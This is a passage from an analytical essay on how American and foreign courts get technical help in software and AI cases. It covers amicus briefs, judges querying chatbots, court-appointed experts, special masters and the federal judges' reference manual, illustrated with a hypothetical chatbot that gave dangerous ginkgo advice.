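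The newer counts measure how many briefs the Court receives or cites. In later testimony, Larsen put the average at about one brief per Supreme Court case in the 1950s and five in the 1990s. For the 2017 to 2025 terms, Supreme Court Report's *Friends of the Court* counts 8,263 briefs in 535 cases that the Court agreed to hear, about 15 per case. Feldman, in *How academic briefs shape Supreme Court decisions*, found that the justices cited 103 briefs by scholars between the 2015–16 and 2024–25 terms. Economics led the empirical fields with seven, and computer science is not among the fields he names. He didn't count how often the justices relied on these briefs for facts, so his figures can't confirm or update Larsen's.

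Not all amici file on their own initiative. In *The Amicus Machine*, Larsen and Devins (2016) describe specialist Supreme Court lawyers who recruit suitable organisations and coordinate what they will argue. A judge who reads ten briefs that agree may therefore be reading the product of a single legal strategy.

### Two attempts to explain software to the Supreme Court

*Google v Oracle* was a dispute over Java, a programming language. Java comes with thousands of ready-made tasks, such as finding the larger of two numbers. Each task has a declaration, which fixes its name and the inputs it takes, and separate implementing code, which performs it. When Google built its Android phone system, it copied about 11,500 lines of declarations and wrote its own implementing code. Programmers who knew Java could then use familiar commands on Android. Oracle, which owned Java, sued for copyright infringement.

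Groups of computer scientists filed briefs supporting Google at several stages. The Supreme Court brief had 83 signers, including designers of widely used programming languages. They explained that an interface, the set of commands through which programs use one another's functions, is different from the code that carries out the commands. They argued that companies had long written new code behind existing interfaces, and that much of modern computing depended on being free to do so. They wanted the Court to reverse an appeals ruling that had alarmed many programmers.

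Breyer's majority opinion in 2021 drew the same technical distinction. He compared a command to keystrokes that send a robot to a particular drawer to fetch a recipe, which a cook then prepares. In this analogy, Google copied the system for finding recipes but wrote its own recipes. Breyer also used the programmers' word for this, "reimplementation", and took his definition from an amicus brief by the R Street Institute, a think tank, rather than from the 83 scientists' brief.

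The scientists were less successful on the law. The Court assumed that copyright could protect the declarations and held that Google's copying was fair use. Justice Thomas, dissenting, also understood the difference between declarations and implementing code, but thought Congress had protected both. He pointed out that Apple and Microsoft had built phone systems without copying Java's declarations. Computer scientists were not unanimous either. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University and two colleagues had supported Oracle in an earlier appeal.

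The majority's account of the technology was sound, but the briefs were not the only reason. A jury had already heard experts on both sides explain the same distinction and had found for Google, so the amici were adding history and context to a record that was already good. An appeals court that hears an AI-harm case after an early dismissal will have no such record.

In *Gonzalez v Google* (2023), the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed in the 2015 Islamic State attacks in Paris, alleged that YouTube had recommended the group's videos to users. Google relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from many claims over what their users post. The Supreme Court had to consider whether that protection also covered recommendations, but no trial had established how YouTube chose them.

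The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, filed a brief with six specialists in recommendation systems, arguing that a site with a huge number of videos has to put them in some order and that no clear technical line separates ordering videos from recommending them. The Integrity Institute, whose members have worked on safety at technology companies, and AlgoTransparency, founded by a former YouTube engineer, filed in support of neither side and stressed the choices a company makes in ordering videos. It can train its system to predict what will keep people watching, or give more weight to signs of quality, and the choice affects how far harmful material spreads.

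Both descriptions can be true. A judge who accepts the first may see recommendations as just part of running a website, while one who accepts the second may see them more as a design that the company could have made safer. At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan joked that the justices were not the nine greatest experts on the internet.

In a three-page unsigned opinion, the Court sent *Gonzalez* back without interpreting Section 230, because of its ruling the same day in *Twitter v Taamneh*. There, Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that the platforms' algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and matched any material with the users most likely to view it. This is close to the first brief's description and leaves out most of the second's. It is also only partly right about machine learning, because a system with no rule favouring violent videos can still learn to promote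 them if they hold people's attention. Thomas's word "appear" reflects that he was working from the allegations in the complaint, but later readers may easily take the sentence as a finding about how recommendation systems work.

### Judges who look things up themselves

Judges can bypass the advocates by doing their own research online, but the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct forbids them to investigate the facts of a case independently, online or otherwise. It doesn't stop them from looking up law or the meanings of words, and they have much more freedom to research general, "legislative" facts.

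Judge Richard Posner tested the limits on judges' own research in *Rowe v Gibson* (2015). An Indiana prisoner with acid reflux, who had no lawyer and no expert, complained that staff gave him his medicine at the wrong times. The prison doctor swore that the timing made no difference. Posner read medical websites, found reason to doubt this, and held that the claim should not have ended without a trial. Judge David Hamilton objected that an appeal court should not use its own research to find a factual dispute.

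The ginkgo customer might welcome a judge like Posner if she couldn't afford a pharmacologist. But if the judge relied on a shop's web page praising ginkgo, she wouldn't find out about the mistake until she read the judgment.

Judges have also begun to ask chatbots questions. In *Snell v United Specialty* (2024), a landscaper wanted his insurer to defend him after a child was hurt on a trampoline he had set into the ground. The lower court had asked whether this work was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeal court in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard the same question, and both answered that it could be. The appeal court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom published the answers in a separate opinion. He suggested that language models might help judges work out what words ordinarily mean, because the models are trained on vast amounts of ordinary writing.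 He acknowledged that they can produce false information and may underrepresent people who write little online.

His experiment showed that two chatbots shared a plausible reading of a word, but not that most English speakers share it. Because of fine-tuning, a chatbot's answer partly reflects what human raters preferred, and asking whether something *is* landscaping may prompt a yes. Comparing the chatbots' answers with a survey of ordinary speakers would have been a better test.

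In *United States v Deleon*, later that year, Newsom asked three models a question about the phrase "physically restrained", ten times each. The answers varied in wording but were much the same in substance. Repeating the question helps account for the randomness in each model's answers, but the 30 answers aren't independent evidence, because the three models probably learned from much of the same text.

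In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court used Microsoft's Copilot to check a party's evidence. A beneficiary claimed that a trustee should have sold a property in the Bahamas years earlier, and his expert had used Copilot to cross-check his calculation of the loss. The expert couldn't remember what he had typed, so Judge Jonathan Schopf's court asked Copilot what $250,000 put into a particular investment fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The court got a different answer on each of three computers: $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

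The three answers differ by only about 0.3%, but a calculation from fixed historical prices should not vary at all. The test gave the judge a good reason to demand an explanation before relying on Copilot. The test couldn't show that the expert's own figure was wrong, because nobody could repeat his prompt. Three answers are also too few to measure how often Copilot errs. Calculating the figure from the fund's published prices would have shown which answer, if any, was right. The court also asked Copilot whether it was reliable enough for court, and it recommended having experts check its work. That advice was sensible, but it is poor evidence about Copilot's accuracy because a chatbot can give it whether its arithmetic is good or bad.

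Schopf ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should hold a hearing on whether to admit it. New York still uses the general-acceptance test that federal courts abandoned in *Daubert*.

Critics object that private research by judges is unfair because the parties can't correct what they don't know about. This objection applies to Posner's use of websites and to both chatbot experiments. Defenders reply that judges have always consulted dictionaries without asking anyone, and that Newsom, who printed his questions and the answers, was more open than a judge who relies on a hunch without saying so. They add that leaving everything to the parties is unfair when one of them is a prisoner without a lawyer.

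The last reply is strong, but it supports helping the prisoner get an expert at least as much as it supports searching the web for him. Also, if judges publish their research only in the judgment, it is too late for anyone to answer it. It would be fairer for judges to send the parties the web pages, or the exact prompts and replies, before ruling, and give them a week or two to respond. Similarly, Larsen wants the Court to flag in advance the factual questions it cares about, and those who file amicus briefs to reveal their data and methods. Brookings' *How to improve technical expertise for judges in AI-related litigation* suggests trying tutorials in appeal courts, so that judges depend less on unchecked briefs and private searches.

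Notice would have helped in *Taamneh*, where the platforms and the families could have told the justices whether "agnostic" was the right word. It would help the ginkgo customer less, because if the judge sent her a chatbot's account of how filters work, she would still need someone to tell her whether it was true.

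## The case for neutral experts: appointed experts, technical advisers and special masters

A judge who can't tell whether a chatbot's account of filters is true could appoint an expert who can. Learned Hand, who doubted that jurors could choose between rival experts, made a similar proposal in 1901. He wanted a board of experts, or a single expert, called by neither side, to advise the jury on the general propositions that applied to the case. The jurors would still decide what had happened. Courts had once got expert help by choosing jurors who knew the relevant trade or by calling in skilled people whose advice the court could take or leave. Letting each side call its own experts was a newer practice, and Hand thought its history explained how it arose but didn't justify keeping it.

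In the ginkgo case, Hand's expert could explain why the same question gets different answers and say whether 1,000 runs are enough to measure a rate. The jury would decide whether the supplement company had been careless.

Hand wrote about juries, but Saks (2023) extends the problem to the judge, who must keep unsound experts from the jury without knowing their subject either. He writes that going by which witness seems more credible is "more of an illusion than a solution". An engineer who has testified forty times may well seem more credible than a graduate student who ran the better test.

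A neutral expert can also obtain evidence that neither side has produced. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), a study for the research agency of the US federal courts, describes a lawsuit over a planned school for disabled children. The claimants said the site lay on an earthquake fault. Both sides had outstanding experts, but the judge thought they had become advocates. He could have ruled that the claimants hadn't proved their case, but the defendants had denied them access to testing that might have proved it. So he reopened the case after the trial and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The judge ordered them, and when they ruled out the danger, he let construction go ahead.

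The ginkgo judge could do much the same by appointing a neutral expert to put the customer's question to the original version of the chatbot. The expert could do this on the developer's premises if the developer was worried about trade secrets. Sometimes the possibility of an appointment is enough to change how the lawyers act. One judge told Cecil and Willging that when he raised it, the lawyers either settled or toned down their experts' claims.

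### What each appointment involves

American federal judges can bring in a neutral specialist as a witness, as a private teacher or as a kind of deputy.

A court-appointed expert is a witness. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, the judge can ask the parties for names but may choose anyone who agrees to serve. The judge tells the expert what to investigate, in writing or at a meeting the parties can attend. The expert reports the findings to all parties, who can question the expert under oath before trial and again in front of the jury. The parties can still call their own experts.

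A technical adviser explains the technology to the judge in private and normally gives no evidence. No rule sets out the job, so judges rely on their inherent power to get the help they need, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1920. The leading case is *Reilly v United States* (1988), in which a trial judge had used an economist to help calculate damages for a baby injured by medical malpractice. The appeal court accepted this but wanted such appointments to be "hen's teeth rare". It held that advisers may not contribute evidence or take over the judge's role. It recommended that judges tell the parties who the adviser will be, so that they can object, and give the adviser a written job description.

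In *TechSearch v Intel* (2002), a patent dispute over microprocessors, another appeal court approved the use of an adviser but asked for further precautions. It said judges should choose advisers openly, deal with any allegation of bias, keep advisers from bringing in outside evidence, and make a record of what advisers teach them.

A special master carries out a defined task for the judge under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Masters—United States* distinguishes masters who decide disputes, usually about discovery, from those who only keep a case moving. In the ginkgo case, a master who understood ML could review the developer's test records and decide which ones the customer's lawyers needed.

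| | Court-appointed expert | Technical adviser | Special master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | The judge, preferably after hearing objections | The judge, after hearing the parties, who may suggest names |
| Who pays | In most civil cases the parties, in shares the judge sets | No rule settles this, so the judge has to arrange it | The parties, or a fund the court controls |
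| What the person may see | Whatever the assignment requires | The evidence already in the case, plus general knowledge of the field | Whatever the appointment order covers; many masters can take evidence |
| Can the parties question this person? | Yes, before and during the trial | Normally no | Not as a witness, but they can object to the master's findings |
| Weight of the result | Evidence, which the judge or jury may reject | None as evidence, though it shapes the judge's understanding | The judge decides disputed findings afresh, unless the parties have agreed otherwise |

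In practice the roles overlap. *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging's later chapter for a judges' reference manual, describes *Renaud v Martin Marietta*, in which residents near a factory said that contaminated drinking water had made them ill. Their experts had estimated eleven years of exposure from a single measurement taken two years after the last alleged exposure. The judge appointed a specialist in geochemistry and hydrology to advise only on whether that was acceptable science. She reported that it was not, and without the estimate the residents lost before trial. They complained that they had never been able to question her. The appeal court replied that the appointed experts in the case had been more like technical advisers than witnesses, so questioning would have been inappropriate.

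The narrow question was a good one. A judge in the ginkgo case could similarly ask a neutral expert whether tests on this month's chatbot support any conclusions about last year's. But the answer in *Renaud* ended the residents' claim, so they should have had a chance to question the person who gave it, whatever her official title.

### How an expert helped change the law on copying software

*Computer Associates v Altai* is probably the best American example of a court-appointed expert in a software case. Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One part of it, ADAPTER, worked as a translator that let the same scheduler run on three IBM operating systems. A programmer named Claude Arney left for a competitor, Altai, and took ADAPTER's source code with him. He used it to write a similar translator called OSCAR, and nobody else at Altai knew that about 30%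 of OSCAR's code came from ADAPTER.

When Computer Associates sued in 1988, Altai locked Arney's copy away and had eight other programmers rewrite OSCAR. Altai conceded that the old version infringed copyright, which cost it $364,444. The hard question was whether the new version infringed too. Hardly any of its lines matched ADAPTER's, but Computer Associates argued that Altai had still copied ADAPTER's structure.

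The leading precedent was *Whelan v Jaslow* (1986), about software for running a dental laboratory. Copyright protects how an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The *Whelan* court treated the program's overall purpose as its one idea, and everything not necessary to that purpose as protected expression. On that view, a rival could write all its own code and still infringe by organising its program in a similar way.

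Judge George Pratt, who tried the case without a jury, expected a lot of conflicting technical evidence. With both companies' consent, he appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under Rule 706. Davis wrote a long report analysing the programs and assessing what the parties' experts had said about them. Both companies then cross-examined him extensively.

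In *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc* (Pratt, 1991), Davis explained that a program is made of smaller programs, which are made of smaller ones still. Each has at least one idea, so a program can't have just one. Many of the small parts are also so routine that almost any programmer would write them in much the same way.

Davis also distinguished a program's text, the written code, from its behaviour, which is what happens when the code runs. A programmer can put the routine that prints an invoice above the routine that adds it up, and the computer can still do the addition first. So "structure" could mean the arrangement of the text or the order of events when the program runs, and the two may be quite different. The *Whelan* court had used "structure", "sequence" and "organization" as synonyms, which Davis called "exactly wrong technically".

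Pratt dropped the *Whelan* test and ruled for Altai on the rewritten program. On appeal, Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*, agreed and set out a test in three steps:

1. Break the program that someone has allegedly copied into layers, from the individual instructions up to its general purpose.
2. At each layer, remove whatever copyright doesn't protect. This includes ideas, anything that efficiency or the surrounding technology dictates, and material that is free for everyone to use.
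3. Compare whatever is left with the other program, and consider how important any copied part is.

Davis's account of programs inside programs makes sense of the layers in the first step, and his point about routine parts supports the second. The test left very little of ADAPTER to compare. For example, both translators requested similar services from the operating system, but the operating system and the scheduling program largely determined which ones.

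Davis didn't supply the whole test. Walker and Pratt took the idea of layers from Learned Hand's 1930 copyright opinion about plays, and Walker took the filtering from the copyright scholar David Nimmer and the treatise named after him and his father, Melville. Cecil and Willging also credit Davis with suggesting alternative legal standards, though Pratt's opinion credits Nimmer for that. An expert in Davis's position may properly tell a judge that an earlier court described programs wrongly. But the judge must decide what copyright ought to protect, and Pratt seems to have kept that question for himself. For instance, he went beyond Davis's analysis when he suggested that a program's behaviour might fall outside copyright altogether.

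Computer Associates complained that Pratt had relied too heavily on Davis's personal opinions. Walker answered that Davis had been "instrumental in dismantling the intricacies of computer science" but that Pratt had decided the case himself. The better technical description didn't settle the legal argument. Butler (1992) objected in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright* that the appeal opinion failed to set out a coherent doctrine.

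### A master too many, and a panel that came late

In December 1997, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson also wanted help with software. The US Justice Department had accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier settlement by making computer manufacturers take its browser, Internet Explorer, along with Windows 95. The settlement allowed Microsoft to sell "integrated" products, so the dispute depended partly on whether Windows and the browser were one product. Jackson appointed, without Microsoft's consent, Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who wrote about the internet, as special master. Lessig was to take evidence and propose findings of fact and legal conclusions.

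Microsoft objected that Lessig was biased because he had once complained about Internet Explorer in an email to someone at Netscape, which made the rival browser. The appeals court cancelled the appointment in June 1998 because the judge had given Lessig too large a role, not because of the email. It held that a case's complexity didn't entitle a judge to hand over the central questions to someone the parties had not accepted.

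Davis had more influence on the law than Lessig ever got the chance to have in that case, and yet his appointment survived. Both companies had agreed to him, they could cross-examine him, and Pratt did the deciding. Lessig would have written something close to a first draft of the judgment. (Jackson later invited him to file an amicus brief in the larger antitrust case against Microsoft, which gave him a say but no power.)

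In the breast-implant litigation, thousands of women alleged that silicone implants had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the federal cases before trial from Alabama, appointed a panel of four scientists under Rule 706 in 1996: an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. They reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. Lawyers questioned them on video so that juries around the country could watch the same testimony.

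The panel seems to have got the science right. The Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government, reviewed the research separately and reached much the same conclusion in 1999. But Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had already filed for bankruptcy by the time Pointer appointed the panel. The panel's neutrality was also disputed. The claimants' lawyers found that the rheumatologist had financial dealings with one of the defendants and asked Pointer to remove him, but Pointer refused.

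A panel like this is worth its cost when many people have the same question. If hundreds of customers had bled after taking a chatbot's advice, one panel could study the chatbot for all of them. But it would need to work much faster than Pointer's did, because a developer might release several new models in two years, whereas silicone stayed the same while the scientists read about it.

### Why so few judges appoint anyone

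Cecil and Willging sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86, or one in five, had appointed an expert under Rule 706, and 45 of those had done so just once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered the question thought such experts would be helpful in at least some kinds of cases.

The researchers then asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Judges could give more than one reason.

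| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---:|
| Few cases are unusual enough to need it | 50 |
| The parties should present the evidence | 39 |
| Suitable neutral people are hard to find | 14 |
| Paying the expert is a problem | 14 |
| The need becomes clear too late | 13 |
| Judges don't know the procedure well | 11 |

The two most common answers are mostly about what judges think their job is, so better procedures alone wouldn't change them. Lateness looks easier to fix. Parties hardly ever ask for a neutral expert, and the judge raised the idea first in 54 of 61 cases. A judge sitting alone can pause a trial to look for an expert, but it is very hard to send a jury home for two months.

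The sensible time to discuss a neutral expert in an AI case is the first case management meeting, before the companies overwrite the disputed version of the system. Waiting to see whether the parties' experts disagree saves nothing if that version is gone by the time the neutral expert needs to test it.

Some of the appointments in the survey were about computers. One judge who had sought help admitted to "almost total ignorance" of software before the trial. Of 65 judges who had appointed an expert, 63 said they were pleased, though these judges had already thought an expert was a good idea.

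The questionnaires went out around 1988, before *Daubert* gave judges more responsibility for checking expert evidence. The procedure doesn't seem to have become common since. In *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013), Sidak, who served as Judge Posner's appointed economist, called it a solution that courts rarely use. *Rule 706* (2015) still described the rule as underused. Brookings reports that appointed experts and technical advisers are both becoming more common, but gives no figures.

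The copyright cases against Anthropic and OpenAI have relied on the parties' own tutorials and experts. In *United States v Google*, about Google's monopoly in internet search, Judge Amit Mehta's judgment of September 2025 set up a neutral technical committee to help enforce it. The judgment also covers Google's generative AI products, and the committee's members must have expertise in fields such as software engineering and AI. Their role is easier to defend than helping to decide who caused an injury, because they help carry out a decision that Mehta has already made.

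### Courts that start with a neutral expert

In Germany, an expert in a civil case normally works for the court. The judge decides which facts need an expert, writes the questions and chooses the person, often from specialists certified by a public body. If the parties agree on someone, the judge has to accept their choice. Either party can challenge the expert for bias on the same grounds as it could challenge a judge.

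The court's expert answers in writing, and the parties can insist on a hearing to ask questions. They can also hire their own experts, but those reports count as part of the party's argument rather than as expert evidence. If such a report seriously contradicts the court's expert, the judge still has to address it and can order a second report. The side that has to prove the point usually pays in advance, and the loser normally bears the cost at the end.

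So a German judge who had to decide what a language model stores, the issue in *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), could ask an expert without treating this as a drastic step. American judges who worry about interfering with the parties' case have no such custom to rely on. The drawback of the German approach is that a great deal depends on one expert. A private report can expose that expert's mistakes, but only if a party can afford to commission one.

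English courts have less drastic options, such as directing the parties to share a single joint expert. The parties choose the expert together if they can, both send instructions, and both are liable for the fee. Each may put written questions to the expert about the report. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that a party with good reason to be unhappy with the joint report may be allowed to get its own. For the ginkgo customer, this could be the cheapest arrangement, since the joint expert would replace three experts rather than be added as a fourth.

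The English assessor is closer to an American technical adviser. Experienced mariners, for example, advise judges on seamanship in cases about collisions at sea. Nobody cross-examines an assessor, but English courts have held since 2004 that the parties to a collision case should see the assessor's advice and be able to comment before the judge relies on it. American judges could easily do the same with technical advisers. Appeal judges can also have lessons. Before the House of Lords heard *Kirin-Amgen*, a 2004 patent case about genetic engineering, an Oxford biochemist gave the judges introductory seminars.

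### How neutral can an AI expert be?

An expert whom neither side hired may still have strong opinions. One judge told Cecil and Willging that in most fields "there is no neutral". An engineer who already believes that models store their training texts will still believe it after being appointed by a judge.

Neutral experts are harder to find in AI because of financial ties to the industry. Many of the people who know how to train a large language model work for a developer, used to work for one or would like to. Universities accept grants and free computing power from the same companies. Brookings, which recommends neutral experts, discloses support from Microsoft and Google, although it says that donations do not influence its findings. Many researchers who avoid the industry's money have campaigned against its products.

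The way judges recruit experts can also make the problem worse. Cecil and Willging found that judges had little trouble finding experts, largely because they asked people they knew. A judge who recruits a friend from the local university may not think to ask who funds the friend's laboratory. Brookings suggests that the parties draw up a joint list of candidates, and that professional organisations set up a referral panel for AI like the one the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs for other sciences. Candidates could also disclose their shares, grants, computing credits and recent job applications before anyone agrees to their appointment.

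Disclosure reveals an expert's financial interests better than their convictions, so it helps to assign a task that neither can easily influence. To measure how often the ginkgo chatbot gives dangerous advice, the judge needs a statistician, a pharmacist and someone who can operate the software, none of whom has to come from a leading AI company. Very few people could find out why the model learned to recommend ginkgo, and most of them probably have ties to the industry. For that question, it would be safer to appoint two or three people with different connections and have them report where they disagree.

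### Does the expert end up deciding the case?

Fifty-eight judges told Cecil and Willging whether the disputed issue was resolved as their appointed expert advised. It was in 51 cases and clearly was not in only two. In the other five, the expert had given no advice or the judge had combined it with other information. Critics could take this as proof that appointed experts decide cases.

The figure alone can't show that, because if judges choose good experts, the experts will usually be right and the results ought to agree with them. Twenty-one of the 51 judges also volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or even the main one. It is more worrying that none of the judges described the cross-examination as rigorous, though most of the experts who testified faced it. In one set of claims by workers, a court-appointed doctor examined every claimant, and the jury followed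 the doctor's finding in every case.

The people who drafted Rule 706 saw this danger. Understanding Evidence's *Court-Appointed Experts* quotes their concern that such experts might acquire an "aura of infallibility" they didn't deserve. The rule lets judges decide whether to tell the jury who appointed the expert. In *Monolithic Power v O2 Micro* (2009), the federal appeals court for patents upheld an appointment, but *Federal Circuit Allows But Discourages Court-Appointed Experts* reports that Judge Randall Rader was troubled by the jury learning that the expert was neutral. Tennessee goes further, as the Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706* generally bars judges from appointing an expert of their own choosing on an issue that a jury will decide.

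Hiding the appointment isn't a good answer, because jurors have reason to care who is paying a witness. It would be better to have the neutral expert report early and give the parties' experts time to find mistakes in the report. (Experiments on expert testimony in general have found smaller effects on jurors than the critics fear.)

A technical adviser's influence is harder to check, because the parties may not know what the adviser said. Suppose the adviser privately tells the ginkgo judge that a chatbot at temperature zero always gives the same answer. This is false, though many engineers would have agreed with it, and the judge might then throw out the customer's 1,000 trials as pointless. If the judge sent the lawyers a note of the conversation, as *TechSearch* recommends, the customer's expert could correct the error.

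A neutral expert helps most when one side can't afford its own expert, which makes paying the neutral one difficult. Thirteen of the 45 judges who had made a single appointment described cases in which at least one party had offered no expert testimony, usually for lack of money. In one, a family said polluted water had injured them, but their lawyer had hired no expert to show that the children were harmed. The judge could have ruled for the defendant, but appointed an expert because children were involved. In ordinary civil cases the parties have to pay the appointed expert, and a party without money can't pay a share. The judge in the ginkgo case could make the two companies pay in advance, but they might recover the cost from the customer if she lost.

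Even a free and perfectly neutral expert answers only the question in the judge's order. If the judge asks whether the chatbot was safe, the expert will have to guess how much danger the law allows. The expert could instead count how often a particular version, with particular instructions, told people that ginkgo was safe with a blood thinner, but a judge has to know something about chatbots already to ask for that count.

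## The case for expert judges: training, reference manuals and specialist courts

A judge who already understood chatbots could write that order without help, and could also tell when a witness was avoiding a question. Suppose the judge asks the developer's expert how often the chatbot calls a dangerous combination safe, and the expert answers that the model scored 94% on a medical licensing exam. This judge would know to ask again despite the high score, because shoppers' questions differ from exam questions, the exam tested the model without the supplement company's instructions, and the exam may have been in the model's training data.

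Judge William Alsup, who later ordered the tutorials on climate science and Claude, showed the advantage of knowing how to program in 2012, when Oracle's case against Google over Java first went to trial. Oracle emphasized nine lines of code that Google had copied, which checked whether a request for part of a list ran past its end. Oracle's lawyer argued that the copying had helped Google bring Android to market sooner. Alsup, who had programmed as a hobby for years, replied that he had often written such code himself and that it was too simple to have saved Google any real time.

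Training also helps when no expert is available. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has heard no witnesses, and a judge in a small case may never hear a good expert. A course for judges costs the ginkgo customer nothing. Supporters conclude that general training favours nobody, because judges take it before her case exists and neither company can slant it towards its own defence, whereas the parties can slant a tutorial.

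### What federal judges are given to read

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* is the standard text for American federal judges. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, produces it with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025 with new chapters on computer science, AI and climate science. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told the earth science magazine Eos that she had used the manual to supplement, and sometimes "to supplant", what lawyers told her.

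Baker and Hobart, who wrote the AI chapter, are both lawyers. They explain neural networks through a surfer named Sam, who wants to go out only in good conditions. Sam multiplies the water temperature, the wave height, the weather and the number of recent shark sightings by weights that reflect how much each matters to him, with a negative weight for sharks, and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the artificial neuron "fires", sending a signal to the next one. A network has layers of these neurons, and training adjusts the weights.

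They also warn judges that engineers use "bias" more broadly than lawyers, who usually mean unfair treatment of a group of people. An engineer can use it for any gap between a system's output and the desired outcome, whatever the cause. One hiring tool favoured applicants who had replaced their computer's default browser. This was supposed to identify people who were good with technology, but it excluded older applicants. The ginkgo chatbot might be biased only in the engineer's sense, because a model that learned from too many shop pages would give equally bad advice to everyone.

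The chapter's best example concerns opacity. Computer scientists at Stanford built a system to find tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and it seemed to do better than doctors. Outside reviewers then found that it sometimes relied on information at the edge of the image showing that the X-ray came from a portable machine. Hospitals use portable machines for patients in their rooms, who are more likely to have lung disease than people who can walk into a doctor's office. A judge who remembers this example will know that a high score doesn't prove a system has learned what it was meant to learn.

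Most of the practical advice takes the form of questions. Several would work well in the ginkgo case.

| Question for judges in the chapter | What it would bring out in the ginkgo case |
|---|---|
| Is the system doing the job its designers intended? | Whether the developer meant the model to give advice about medicines |
| What are its false positive, false negative or hallucination rates, and how do they relate to this case? | How often it calls a dangerous combination safe, rather than how often it makes any kind of mistake |
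| Does it perform as well in real use as in testing? | Whether the supplement company's twenty friendly questions resembled those of real customers |
| Could the wording of a prompt bias the output? | Whether "Can I take ginkgo?" gets a more dangerous answer than "Is ginkgo risky?" |
| Who monitored the system after release? | Which company could have noticed the bad answers first |

Baker and Hobart add that a qualified expert should be able to answer such questions credibly, so judges can use them to spot an unsuitable witness quickly. They are also sceptical of companies that cite trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how a system works, since judges can order the other side to keep the information confidential. The chapter has dozens of questions, though, and little advice on which to ask first. Many of them concern facial recognition or software that predicts reoffending, because the chapter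 mainly covers AI as evidence and as a tool for judges, with much less on AI that has injured someone.

Baker and Hobart's chapter gives large language models only a few pages. They explain that these models use statistics to complete sentences, represent parts of words as numbers, and can invent facts and legal cases. They don't explain that the software draws each fragment of a reply at random, that human raters' preferences shape the answers, or that a business adds its own standing instructions. A judge who had read only this chapter might not see why the customer's expert ran the same question 1,000 times, or think to order the supplement company to hand over its instructions.

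The chapter doesn't cover agents built on language models, which carry out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web, running code and sending emails. If an agent ordered the wrong medicine for a customer, the court would have to find out which step went wrong, what the agent had permission to do and whether anyone was supposed to approve the order. The chapter's questions about testing and monitoring would still help, but the judge would have to work out the rest.

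Some of the technical statements are also wrong or confusing. The main text suggests that engineers may not be able to tell how many layers a network has, while the glossary correctly says that engineers decide this. The glossary also describes a learning system as gradually changing its code, rather than its weights, and confuses a success rate with confidence in a single result. The FBI reported that its facial recognition system was 86% accurate at finding the right person when it produced a list of fifty possible matches. The glossary takes this to mean that the system has 86% confidence that the match is on the list, but the chance is zero if the person's photograph isn't in the database.

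### How fast the text goes out of date

Two years before the chapter, Baker and Hobart wrote a longer guide for the Federal Judicial Center with Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, called *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (2023). Comparing the two shows which parts of the guide lasted.

| | 2023 guide | 2025 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| How general AI has become | All AI in use is "narrow", meaning good at a single kind of task | Somewhere between narrow and general, although the glossary repeats the 2023 statement |
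| Main lessons for judges | Nine | Eleven, although the text still promises nine; the new ones cover explainability and hallucination |
| Size of Google's search software | Over two billion lines of code | 200,000 to 300,000 lines; the two billion are for the whole of Google |
| Finding tumours | AI is generally more accurate than people | AI is, or may soon be, more accurate for certain tumours |
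| First question to ask | How is AI being used in court or to inform judges' decisions? | How is the model being used, in court or outside it, and is that what its designers intended? |

The correction about Google is reassuring because somebody evidently checked the earlier figure, which was several thousand times too high. But the descriptions of what AI can do were outdated within two years, and the glossary was already out of date when it was published. The suggested questions for judges remain much more useful. In 2023, Baker and colleagues were already telling judges to ask about error rates and about the difference between laboratory tests and real use, and both questions apply equally well to a chatbot.

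The previous edition of the manual came out in 2011. A chapter about language models can't go that long without revision, and Baker and Hobart expected the field to change before their chapter was printed. The Federal Judicial Center could keep the questions in the book, put the account of current systems online with a date on every page, and revise that account at least twice a year. Judges would then need to record which version they had read.

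### The climate chapter

The manual's chapter on climate science stayed in the judges' edition for just over five weeks. On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general, led by John McCuskey of West Virginia, demanded that the Federal Judicial Center withdraw it. *Authors' Defense of the “Reference Guide on Climate Science”* (Wentz and Horton, 2026) reports that four days later, 22 of them urged Congress to investigate the centre and perhaps end its funding. On 6 February the centre's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied that the centre "has omitted" the chapter. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) describes her letter as one sentence long. A letter that short had little room to identify a scientific mistake, so the timing is the best evidence of why the centre acted.

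The attorneys general called the chapter advocacy. Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, who wrote it, both have ties to a climate law centre at Columbia University. The attorneys general also complained that the two had ignored experts who disagreed with them, including those behind a recent Department of Energy report. That objection is weak, because climate scientists had criticised that report extensively. Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said that a committee of judges and scientists had reviewed the draft and that a separate group had reviewed it anonymously.

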